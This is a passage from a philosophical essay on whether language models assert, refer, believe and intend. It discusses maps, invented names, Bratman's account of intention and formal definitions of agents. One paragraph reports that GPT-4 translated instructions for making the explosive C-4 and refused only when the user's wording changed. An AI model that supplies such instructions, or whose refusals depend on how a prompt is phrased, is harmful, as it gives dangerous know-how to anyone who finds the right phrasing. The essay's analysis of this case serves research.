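5. Asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when an assertion fully succeeds, and this requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
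6. Present-day language models therefore can't assert anything.

Almotahari suggests that we may learn from language models as we learn from reliable clocks, by observing them rather than taking their word. Calling their outputs "quasi-assertions" wouldn't help. If quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, the models can't do it either, and if it doesn't, it passes on knowledge in a different way from assertion.

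The second step is the most doubtful. Almotahari supports it by saying it is unfair to benefit from someone's respect without returning it. But we can be unfair only to something we can wrong. A model might reliably give proper weight to what its users want even if nothing they did could wrong it. It would then have the disposition described in the first step, but we would owe it nothing. Almotahari would reply that such a disposition isn't really discursive respect, because it doesn't create an obligation to return it. That reply makes the conclusion depend more on the moral status of language models than on how they converse. The argument also uses "assertion" in a technical sense that, as Almotahari accepts, excludes the statements of very young children.

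One could instead treat chatbots as proxies for the companies that run them. Williams and Bayne object that a proxy normally has an obvious principal, like the father who wanted flour, whereas a chatbot will answer questions that nobody at the company has considered. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that the commitments people make in speech hold between particular speakers. If Ann asks a chatbot to justify its answer, making its owner liable for that answer doesn't give her anyone to argue with.

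Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", a category they base on how children come to make assertions. Green and Michel would probably resist this, since they criticise Nickel for suggesting that something could perform a speech act to a limited degree. But children seem to become answerable gradually. Parents let a toddler's false statements pass, then start to ask "Are you sure?", and only later blame the child for saying things without reason to think them true. Chatbots resemble a child partway through this process in that they can often answer "Are you sure?", but nobody yet knows whether it makes sense to blame them when they answer badly.

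## What books and maps say, and who says it

A dictionary contains tens of thousands of sentences, most of them true, yet few people would say that it knows any of them. McCarthy could credit a thermostat with three beliefs, even though it contains no sentences, because its states affect what it does.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that we can learn from an object that knows nothing, such as a dictionary. Tracks in the snow can teach us which animals have passed, but the snow only carries that information and doesn't know it. Hofweber and colleagues use this point against a quick argument that language models have beliefs, which holds that a model that reliably gives the capital of France must know it, and that whatever knows something also believes it.

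Hofweber and colleagues hold that a state is a belief only if being false is enough to make it defective. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. They argue that the states of a model trained only to predict text don't meet this condition, because a false but simple picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text. Further training that rewards true answers could change this.

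A dictionary's entries seem to meet the condition, since a false definition is defective simply because it is false, and the publisher ought to correct it. But the entries aren't the dictionary's beliefs, so the condition can't be sufficient. Hofweber and colleagues describe it only as a minimal requirement. Also, only readers, not the dictionary itself, do anything with the entries.

### The phone book

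In the early 1980s, hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which listed people by number instead of by name. A hacker who had only a number could look up the name, call the person and use the name to win their confidence. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) point out that an ordinary phone book contains the same information but was almost useless for this purpose.

Suppose the phone book has 100,000 listings. A reader who has a name can open the book in the middle, see which half the name must be in, and repeat. She needs at most 17 looks, because halving 100,000 seventeen times leaves less than one listing. A reader who has only a number must check the listings one by one and will go through about 50,000 on average. Kirsh's measure of explicitness, which counts the work needed to extract information, would therefore have two values for the same book, depending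 on the question.

Elga and Rayo think people's memories work the same way. Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. Does he believe that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden? If he does, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he shouldn't be able to answer either.

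They conclude that we have to say what information a person can use in each situation, and they do this with an "access table" that lists the two side by side. In Jack's table, the entry for "given a name, asked for the apartment" contains the fact about Beatrice Ogden, and the entry for "given an apartment, asked for the name" is empty. Solving a puzzle can change someone's table without teaching them anything new. Most people struggle at first to think of an English word ending in "mt", though they have known how to spell "dreamt" for years.

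An access table doesn't require any stored sentences. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with people who order books and care only that they arrive quickly, not whether the seller took them from a warehouse or printed them on demand. But if the situations in the table are too specific, it only lists what the person does and explains nothing. The same demand for economy favoured the robot's goal over a table of its turns.

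We could make an access table for the phone book too, but it would describe what a reader can do with the book, whereas Jack does the remembering himself. A directory enquiries service with a clerk and a phone book is more like Jack, because callers can ask it for a number and get one, and might naturally say that it knows the number. When somebody started using the book to answer questions, it became part of a system that knows things.

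### What a map fixes without printing it

A book at least prints the sentences that people attribute to it. A map also has contents that nobody wrote. Consider a map, drawn to scale, that shows ten towns. Each town makes a pair with nine others, and counting each pair once gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 distances. None of them appears in print. The mapmaker only had to place ten dots, which takes two coordinates each, or 20 numbers in all. Anyone can then work out the distance between two towns from their coordinates:

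distance = scale × √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

With 100 towns, 200 coordinates fix 4,950 distances. These distances are implicit contents of the map, because they follow from where the dots are.

Maps can't easily avoid giving extra information. *Language of Thought*, a set of lecture notes on alternatives to Fodor's theory, uses Tasmania as an example. A map that shows Tasmania is an island also has to show that it lies south of the Australian mainland, whereas a sentence can state that Tasmania is an island without giving its location.

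If the mapmaker moves one dot, all nine distances to that town change together. Someone who kept a written list of the 45 distances would have to correct nine entries, and might miss one. A list can also contain distances that no arrangement of dots on a flat map could show, such as 10 km from Ayton to Beeby, 10 km from Beeby to Corfe, and 50 km from Ayton to Corfe.

Not everything we can measure on a map is part of its content. On a road map at a scale of 1:250,000, a line one millimetre wide would represent a motorway 250 metres wide, but drivers know that the line's width indicates the kind of road, not its actual width. On the London Underground map, the order of stations along each line matters a great deal, but the distances between them mean very little. Whether a map represents distances or connections depends on conventions that mapmakers and readers share, not on anything in the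 ink.

These conventions also help to settle who is responsible for the unwritten contents. A publisher that prints a scale on its map invites readers to measure distances, and so commits itself in advance to those distances, even if nobody there has ever thought about how far it is from Ayton to Corfe. A reader who runs out of petrol because one of them was badly wrong has a fair complaint. A town can commit itself in much the same way to the letters that its speed cameras send out.

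### Belief as a map

A driver can act on what a map shows, but books and maps do not act on the information they contain. In *General Propositions and Causality*, a manuscript from 1929, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". The phrase "by which we steer" distinguishes a believer from a book or map. According to *The Next Swan*, an essay on his work, Ramsey measured the strength of a belief by how far a person would act on it, not by how strongly they felt it. He applied the description to beliefs that people hold consciously and express in words or images, not to mere habits, such as an animal's avoidance of food it has learned is harmful.

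David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson developed the comparison into a rival to Fodor's theory in their 1996 textbook on the philosophy of mind. On the map theory, a person has a large structure that represents many things about the world at once, rather than a separate inner sentence for each belief. When we say she believes the museum is north of the station, we are picking out one of the things this structure represents.

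This theory deals neatly with a problem that Fodor had to handle by separating core cases of belief from derivative ones. Most people believe that the solar system has fewer than 100 planets, fewer than 101, and so on without end. They can't store a sentence for each of these beliefs, but one small map of the solar system covers them all. The theory can also explain why thought is systematic. If someone's map can show Ayton north of Beeby, it can also show Beeby north of Ayton.

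Blumson argues in *Mental Maps* that this last point helps Fodor more than it hurts him. We work out what a map represents from its symbols and their arrangement, just as we work out what a sentence means from its words and their order. Blumson concludes that maps and languages have the same kind of structure, so the possibility of mental maps doesn't undermine the argument that thought has such a structure. If that is right, systematicity gives us little reason to choose between inner sentences and inner maps, and a chess program's record of the board can be described as either.

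The map theory may attribute too many beliefs. Someone with an accurate mental map of the ten towns would believe all 45 distances and, for every two of them, which is longer. That makes another 990 beliefs, most of which she has never considered. Elga and Rayo's distinction lets us say that her map fixes all these contents but only some are available to her for a given purpose. Jack's memory shows that the theory needs some such addition, because a map with Beatrice Ogden's name on apartment 23-H should be readable in either direction.

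The University of Hong Kong's philosophy department lists further difficulties in its course notes. Maps don't seem to model reasoning well, and it is hard to see how they could represent beliefs about logic, or beliefs with "if" or "or" in them. Suppose Ben believes his keys are in the car or the kitchen. A single map has to put them in one place or leave them out. He could have two maps, one for each possibility, but something would have to mark them as alternatives, and that mark would function as the word "or".

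Ramsey had already treated some general beliefs differently, arguing in the same manuscript that laws of nature are rules for judging, of the form "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G". A person uses such a rule to extend the map when they come across something new. The map theory is therefore most convincing for beliefs about where things are and how they are arranged, and probably has to be supplemented for other beliefs.

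### What makes a map a map of London

Hilary Putnam began *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant crawling across a patch of sand. By chance, its track looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam thought most people would agree, after a little reflection, that the ant has not drawn a picture of Churchill. It has never seen him or a picture of him, and it did not intend to depict him. It would make no difference if the track had spelled out his name.

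Correspondence alone doesn't make something a map of London. Two copies of the same street map correspond to each other much more closely than either does to London, but neither is a map of the other. London also corresponds to its maps exactly as closely as they correspond to it, but it doesn't represent them. And a map doesn't need to correspond perfectly, since an inaccurate map of London is still a map of London.

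In an online exchange about how the brain models the world, a researcher suggested that a clear case of a map of London meets three conditions. Many of its features correspond to features of London, it came from a process that tends to produce such correspondences, and it is useful for getting around London. A perfect map produced by accident would fail only the second. The researcher compared such a map to a virus, which is alive in some ways but not in others, and thought that arguing about whether it "really" represents London was a waste of time.

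A critic replied that the accidental map is not a borderline case, because it represents London no more than a cloud represents a face it happens to look like. The critic also thought that something could represent a thing without corresponding to it or being useful. A man giving directions might hold up his right fist for the petrol station and his left for the next junction. His right fist stands for the petrol station even though it looks nothing like one, and even if the driver misunderstands him. A diary in a code that nobody else can read still records what happened to its author.

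A map's usefulness in a place isn't enough to make it a map of that place, either. In a well-known story, which may not be true, soldiers lost in the Alps found their way back to camp with a map that later turned out to be of the Pyrenees.

The researcher suggested that the two of them could define "represent" differently and have nothing left to disagree about. But how the accidental map came about affects whether someone should rely on it. Suppose a walker has checked fifty streets on a map and found them all in the right place. If a surveyor made the map, she has good reason to trust it about the next street, but if she knows that the lines are the result of pure chance, her fifty successes give her no reason to.

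The makers' intentions explain the fist, the diary and most printed maps. Users' intentions can matter too. If a tourist finds the accidental map, checks it carefully and starts to navigate by it, he has plausibly turned it into a map of London. But intentions can't explain all representation, because an intention is itself about something. A mapmaker's intention to draw London is about London, though nobody intended it to be. Putnam used his ant example to raise this problem about the mind, since words and pictures in someone's head don't seem to refer to anything by themselves any more than lines in the sand do.

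The researcher's condition about process is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to intend anything. It applies to a mapmaker and to a learning algorithm that builds an accurate model because accurate models make better predictions. The critic accepted that something like this condition might be necessary, but denied that the process had to aim at resemblance. By the end, both were close to the view Spitzer took from Dretske, that a representation must have the function of carrying information.

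### Photocopiers and word-sampling models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, but nobody wrote most of the sentences they produce. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared them to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people already know, and she and three co-authors restated this view in *Science* in 2025. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald develop a version they call "bibliotechnism", which adds that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning in their output must be derived meaning.

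Lederman and Mahowald begin with a biographer who writes the word "Shakespeare". Her word refers to the poet, and so does the same word in a printed copy of her book. If a page of that copy blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied, the word on the photocopy refers to him too. Nobody has to supervise the copying or intend anything by it, as long as the right kind of causal chain leads back to a word that somebody meant.

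Lederman and Mahowald then consider looser kinds of copying. Some simple programs produce text by choosing each word according to how often it follows the preceding words in a large collection of human writing. A program that looks at the previous 999 words will in practice reproduce long passages, as a photocopier would. One that ignores the previous words and picks each word at random still copies individual words, and its "Shakespeare" still refers to Shakespeare. But if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, just as it would if wind had blown sand into the shape of those words.

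Another program takes a sentence and replaces each name with a randomly chosen one. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it before, but it is meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald explain the difference by saying that this program is sensitive to the structure of what it copies. Their rough test for sensitivity to a feature is whether the output reliably has the feature when the source text does and reliably lacks it when the source text doesn't.

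Lederman and Mahowald propose that the program must be sensitive to intelligibility. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Sensitivity to grammar isn't enough, because a grammatical string can be nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Language models seem to meet the condition, since they nearly always produce intelligible text and would produce gibberish if their developers trained them on gibberish. Their words therefore inherit meanings from the words in the training text, and their sentences inherit what Lederman and Mahowald call the "glue" that holds words together.

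This account explains how a new sentence can have derived meaning, and it allows for false sentences. But the comparison with copying is strained. Each photocopy has one original, whereas a language model's training blends the effects of thousands of uses of a word. If the model writes that John Smith was a brewer, its training text may mention hundreds of John Smiths, and it need not have "copied" any particular one. The surrounding words may settle which John Smith the sentence is about, but in that case the causal chain isn't enough by itself.

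Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen also defend the claim that words in a model's output can refer, by appealing to what they call a word's natural history. English speakers refer to H₂O when they say "water", even if they can't tell it apart from some other liquid, because the word's history involves H₂O. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's natural history doesn't generally explain why it refers to what it does, so this quick argument fails. The objection has less force against Lederman and Mahowald, because they can leave open why the biographer's own word refers to Shakespeare, as long as copying it preserves the reference. According to another reply, the argument from history works only for a narrow class of expressions, and the same criticism applies to Lederman and Mahowald.

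### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism has more trouble with names that a model invents. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But the model can't have copied that reference from its training text if nobody had called him that before.

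In another task, a model would draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts, and describe it using those names. This would be a stronger case, because the named parts would not have existed until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald did not measure whether any model could do this. They cited related abilities, assumed success, and asked what would follow. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that failure would be "quite interesting" too. To test this properly, a researcher could ask the model which named part is to the left of which, then alter the picture and check whether the answers change.

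If these names refer and the model has no attitudes of its own, the names must get their reference from someone else's attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might supply it, beginning with those who rate a model's answers during training. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that these ratings connect a model's words to the world. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful. They conjecture that such models could do the naming task well enough that the case for their words referring would be equally strong.

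A model's words might instead refer to things because of what its creators intended. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, and its reading is about that temperature because its makers intended all its readings to work that way. But suppose one team builds a language model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds an identical one as a chatbot. Lederman and Mahowald find it odd to say that only the second team's model produces meaningful names. Such a difference would be less odd for an instrument, since the same metal strip can be part of a thermometer in one workshop and a paperweight in another, and it indicates the temperature only in the thermometer.

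Perhaps the user who typed the request intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to whoever best fitted the description. In response, Lederman and Mahowald imagine feeding a model random strings of words until one happens to be their request. They think the name would still refer to Robespierre, though no user intended anything. This case is hard to judge because they said earlier that a sentence produced by picking words at random means nothing, which implies that the model's input would not be a request at all.

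The last possibility is that readers supply the reference, which Lederman and Mahowald think is the best option for a bibliotechnist. A simple version, on which a text means whatever its readers would take it to mean, has a counterexample. If someone wrote "Shakespeare was born in 1564" in the sand on a beach, and the wind produced identical marks further along, readers would understand both in the same way, but only the person's marks would mean anything.

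Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever set out a subtler version in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They interpret a text in the way that would give its interpreter the most knowledge. This presumably excludes the wind, whose marks are too random for anyone to learn from. Lederman and Mahowald reply with the example of a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like the English word "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, but it doesn't mean what the English word means.

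Cappelen and Dever could avoid this result by adding a condition about causal history. The frog's croak has no connection to anyone's use of the word "rain", whereas nearly all the words around "Marion Starlight" come from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim to have ruled out such a repair.

There may also be an easier way for a new name to inherit its reference. Hospitals use software that replaces each patient's name with a code, so that "Ann Smith" becomes "Patient 4471" throughout her records. The code refers to Ann although nobody had used it for her before, and the software needs no intentions to assign it. If a language model produces "Marion Starlight" by a process that starts from text about Robespierre and reliably keeps track of him, the new name might inherit its reference in much the same way. A defender of Lederman and Mahowald could reply that the code refers to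 Ann because of the hospital's intentions. That reply would return to their objection about creators, which relies on the intuition about the two teams. The comparison helps less with the named picture, because there is no earlier text about the object.

### From a new name to an intention

If none of these explanations works, Lederman and Mahowald have the following argument.

1. In the model's text, "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre.
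2. A new name gets its reference either from people's attitudes or from the attitudes of whatever introduced it.
3. People's attitudes don't explain the reference of this name.
4. The model that introduced it therefore has attitudes of its own. On the standard theory of naming, which comes from Saul Kripke, these include an intention to use the name for a particular individual.

Lederman and Mahowald claim that such names give us some evidence, but not proof, that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can accept everything they say about ordinary words but reject the first step, and say that the invented name only appears to refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply, but anyone who gives it has to say that an apparently meaningful description of Robespierre is not about him.

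Interpretationism makes the conclusion less surprising. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation of behaviour by whether its predictions are accurate, whether they cover many independently described situations, and how easy they are to work out. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model may then write that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Nobody could predict these answers from a full description of the model's training text and billions of internal numbers. It is much easier to predict them by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor.

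Attributing beliefs to a model can help us predict what it will say even when it makes things up. If it writes, without any evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put her office in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu kept contradicting one another, attributing beliefs about her to the model would no longer help us predict what it says. If this happened with every subject, an interpretationist would conclude that the model had no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald stress that none of this requires the model to be conscious or to have a separate internal representation for each belief.

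The example of Lu supports attributing beliefs to the model. To introduce a name as Kripke describes, the model would also need an intention, and Lederman and Mahowald move quickly from beliefs to intentions by treating beliefs, desires and intentions together. Describing a man under a new name once is fairly weak evidence of a commitment to use the name for him. The evidence would be stronger if the model kept to the new name when a user tried to trick it into using the real one, and if it could find different ways to avoid the real name as the conversation changed.

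## Goals and intentions without a stored plan

People use the word "intention" for at least four things, and each needs different evidence. An artefact has a purpose, which is whatever its makers or users want it to do. A system can home in on an outcome, reaching it from different starting points and correcting for disturbances. A creature can want an outcome. And an agent can commit itself to a plan to bring an outcome about, which is an intention in the strict sense. A language model that kept using an invented name while users tried to trick it into using the real one would be doing more than wanting to use the invented name.

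### From a lever to a person

A lever has only a purpose. Someone who pushes a crowbar under a crate wants it to lift the crate, but if the crowbar slips, it does not move itself back into place.

A heat-seeking missile also has a purpose, but it homes in on its target too. Its sensor tracks the heat of an aircraft's engine and its fins keep turning it towards that heat, so it can follow an aircraft that swerves. It may follow a burning flare just as readily. One rule linking the direction of the heat to the angle of the fins explains all this behaviour, so on Bennett's unity condition we have no reason to add that the missile wants to hit anything.

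The bacterium *E. coli* swims fairly straight for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food has been rising, so it drifts towards the food without steering. A single rule covers this behaviour, as one does the missile's, so Bennett's test classes the two together. Unlike the missile, the bacterium was not built for a purpose. Food is good for it, whereas nothing is good or bad for a missile, and this difference may look like a first step towards wanting. McCarthy, who attributed a goal to a thermostat, would presumably attribute one to both the bacterium and the missile.

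A person can want something and settle on doing it without having a purpose in the way a lever does. Having a purpose, wanting something and settling on doing it are therefore not successive levels that each include the one before. Wanting also occurs without much planning. A dog that barks, scratches at the door and fetches its lead plainly wants to go out, whether or not it has settled on anything.

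### What an intention adds to a desire

Many philosophers have explained intentions through desires and beliefs. On their account, a man raises his arm with the intention of hailing a taxi if he wants a taxi, believes that raising his arm will get him one, and raises it for that reason. They don't count the intention as a further state of mind beyond the desire and belief. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) starts instead from intentions about the future and treats them as parts of plans.

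Bratman summarises the account in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), using his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. The intention controls his conduct. If he plans to take a taxi at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one. The intention also prompts him to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. His other intentions limit his options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he intends to meet a friend then, so he compares the taxi with the bus.

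Once Bratman intends to fly on Sunday, he also doesn't reconsider unless something relevant changes, and sometimes not even then. Suppose he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds that the theatre tickets cost more than he expected. He might change his mind if he reconsidered, but doing so takes time and may upset other plans. If the gain would be smaller than the trouble, he can reasonably buy the ticket anyway. So an agent can reasonably do something that it would have rejected on reconsideration.

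People need intentions, on this view, because they can't deliberate instantly and have to coordinate. Bratman's wife can meet him at the airport only if he has settled when he will arrive. Coordination also explains why intentions, unlike desires, have to be consistent. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman notes that he can sensibly want to play basketball and to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

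That paper contains an example that poses a problem for inferring intentions from behaviour. A man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but each is hard to hit, so trying for both improves his chances of a reward. He intentionally hits target 1, yet Bratman argues that he did not intend to hit it. He tried equally hard for both targets, so if he had intended to hit target 1, he would also have intended to hit target 2. Intending to hit both would have been irrational, because he knew he couldn't, but it was perfectly sensible to try for each.

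Someone watching only the man's left hand would see skilled corrections toward target 1. She would see the same corrections if target 1 were the only target and he did intend to hit it. The corrections show what he is trying to achieve, but to learn what he intends, she would also need to know how this attempt fits with his beliefs and other plans.

### Two chess players

Resistance to reconsideration is hard to observe for a different reason. Two hypothetical chess programs search to the same depth and score positions with the same formula. One, the searcher, starts a new search at every move and keeps nothing from the last one. The other, the planner, stores its chosen plan. Before each planned move, it checks only that the move doesn't lose a piece, and it searches again only if the move fails this check or the opponent captures something.

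Suppose that on move 12 both programs choose between attacking the enemy king and advancing pawns on the other side of the board. The table shows the score, in pawns, that a full search would give each option.

| Move | Attack | Advance | Searcher plays | Planner plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Attack | Attack |
| 13 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Attack | Attack |
| 14 | 0.48 | 0.50 | Advance | Attack |

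For two moves nobody could tell the programs apart. On move 14 the searcher drops the attack for a gain of 0.02 of a pawn, while the planner continues it. If a full search takes three minutes and the check takes ten seconds, the planner has given up 0.02 of a pawn to save nearly three minutes, which may well be worthwhile. If so, this is what Bratman would describe as a case in which reconsidering would change the decision but isn't worth the time.

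An observer who sees a chess program still attacking on move 14 can't be sure that it has a plan. A program that searches for moves without a stored plan would also keep attacking if its scoring formula gave slightly more credit for pieces near the enemy king. The observer can attribute the goal of winning to the program just from knowing that its moves tend to win, but to attribute an intention to attack, she needs to know that it would have chosen differently if it had started fresh from the current position.

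She can test this if the same position can arise in two games, one in which the program has begun the attack and another in which it has begun the advance. A searcher ignores how the position came about, so it will play the same move in both games, whatever its formula, while a planner may play different moves.

But the test isn't sufficient, because McCarthy's thermostat would pass it without ever working out how to achieve anything. The thermostat leaves the heating alone within a degree of the set temperature, so its past affects what it does. At exactly the set temperature, the heating will be on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down. This gap is even useful, because it stops the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

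A chess program that stores a plan might still not have an intention. If it has stored only a list of moves, it can't continue when the opponent blocks the third one. It comes closer to having an intention if it has stored the aim of attacking and then looks for another way to bring a rook over, while ignoring moves that would get in the rook's way. This requires some state that lasts from one move to the next. Bratman's account doesn't require that state to be a sentence such as "attack the king", so a set of numbers that made the search favour certain squares could serve instead.

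Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, holds that a human intention is a desire in the right setting rather than a separate state. Someone intends an outcome if she desires it, believes that a certain situation will arise in which some behaviour would make the outcome more likely, and would begin that behaviour, without further practical reasoning, on believing that the situation had arisen. The last condition also separates the two chess players. Before its third move, the searcher has more reasoning to do, however good the move looked two moves earlier, whereas the planner has almost none. Sinhababu presents these conditions as sufficient but not necessary, and he allows for artificial systems whose intentions are not made of desires and beliefs at all. So the searcher's failure to meet them removes one reason for thinking that it has intentions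 about its later moves, but doesn't prove that it has none.

### Definitions that need no stored goal

Computer scientists have tried to define agents and intentions by what a system would do if the world worked differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does given what it observes. The robot with the moved charger illustrated this definition.

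Their example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that someone reverses the odds, so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time. Once the mouse has learned this from repeated trials, it should go left. If it does, it counts as an agent, while a clockwork mouse that still runs right does not.

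A further test identifies the mouse's goal. If the mouse got the cheese equally often wherever it stood, it would stop adapting to changes in how slippery the ice was, but it would still adapt to a change in the cheese as long as its choice could make a difference. Kenton and colleagues infer from this, without needing to inspect the mouse's brain, that the mouse values its position only as a means and the cheese for its own sake.

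The definition also avoids a problem they find in the test by Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, as if chosen to stop the water. But it wouldn't be a different size if the pipe were wider, so under this definition it is not an agent.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether something is an agent depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If an engineer replaced a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight into where simple systems get their goals, but someone who asks about a thermostat's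 goals may be asking about the device itself rather than its designers. Shannon's chess program would not be an agent on its own either. If bishops began to move like rooks, it would keep searching by the old rules until a programmer changed them, yet it surely pursues checkmate more flexibly than a thermostat pursues warmth. Kenton and colleagues also say that a network trained by reward is in general not an agent by their definition once its training has ended.

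*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts, as when a man raises his arm with the intention of hailing a taxi. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson once held that such phrases redescribe the action in terms of a desire and a belief, rather than referring to any state of the agent. On that view, an agent can act with an intention without having a stored plan.

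In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The payment is worth 100 to him and losing the garage costs him 40, so the fire leaves him with 60, while doing nothing leaves him with 0. If he were sure of the payment anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, which is more than 60, so he intended to get the payment. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

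People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice, for example, gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would make an alternative just as good if they were all guaranteed. For Alice, this set includes all three of her reasons but not the charity's newsletter, which she will also receive.

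Because it is hard to tell what an artificial system values, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition, in which a system intends an outcome if its behaviour changes when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always chooses the best policy and changes policy only for a strict gain. They apply the behavioural version to a program trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the program still went to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. A program trained with coins in many places changed its route, so it did intend to get the coin.

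They also told GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user said the word, and then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it went on hinting. By the definition, it intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple".

One of the paper's own tests shows how the behavioural version of the definition can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Its behaviour changed when the outcome was guaranteed, so on a simple reading of the definition, it had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. A more likely explanation is that GPT-4 recognised from the extra sentence what the instructions were for. Guaranteeing an outcome by mentioning it in the prompt also gives the model new information, and the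 definition can't separate the effect of the guarantee from the effect of that information.

The definition also doesn't distinguish between the two chess players. Ward and colleagues say it captures commitment because it applies to the choice of a whole policy, which fixes the agent's future decisions. But "start a new search at every move" is also a policy, and the searcher can follow it for a whole game without being committed to any line of play.

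### Looking for plans inside networks

If behaviour is a poor guide to plans, it makes sense to look for them inside the network. Researchers mostly do this in two ways. They train a probe, a simple program meant to read a given fact from the network's activity, or they intervene, changing the activity in one place and checking whether the output changes. A probe can show that information about the future is present, but only an intervention can show that the network uses it, as Bratman's condition of control requires.

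Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. They examined the network it uses to propose a move from the current position without explicit search. They chose tactical puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without thinking ahead. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. They also intervened on the network and found that activity on the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on the move it chose. Some components carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones.

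Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions. The network also seemed to consider several lines of play at once, which is closer to deliberating than to having decided. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined "forgotten" puzzles, whose solution appears partway through the network's computation but isn't the move it finally chooses. It concluded that preferences learned in training can override the look-ahead. So the look-ahead helps to control the move in some positions but not in others. It doesn't resist reconsideration at all, because the network recalculates everything from the board at each move. Leela's look-ahead makes it a very good searcher, in the sense used for the two chess players.

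A network that carries activity over from one move to the next is a better candidate. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied one that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a planning procedure or a model of the game to search with.

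Bush and colleagues trained probes for concepts relevant to planning, traced how plans formed in the network's activity, and then altered the represented plans to confirm that they affected the network's behavior. The network began to form plans at about the same point in training as it began to do better with extra time to compute. Its planning strongly resembled a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, following several routes in parallel.

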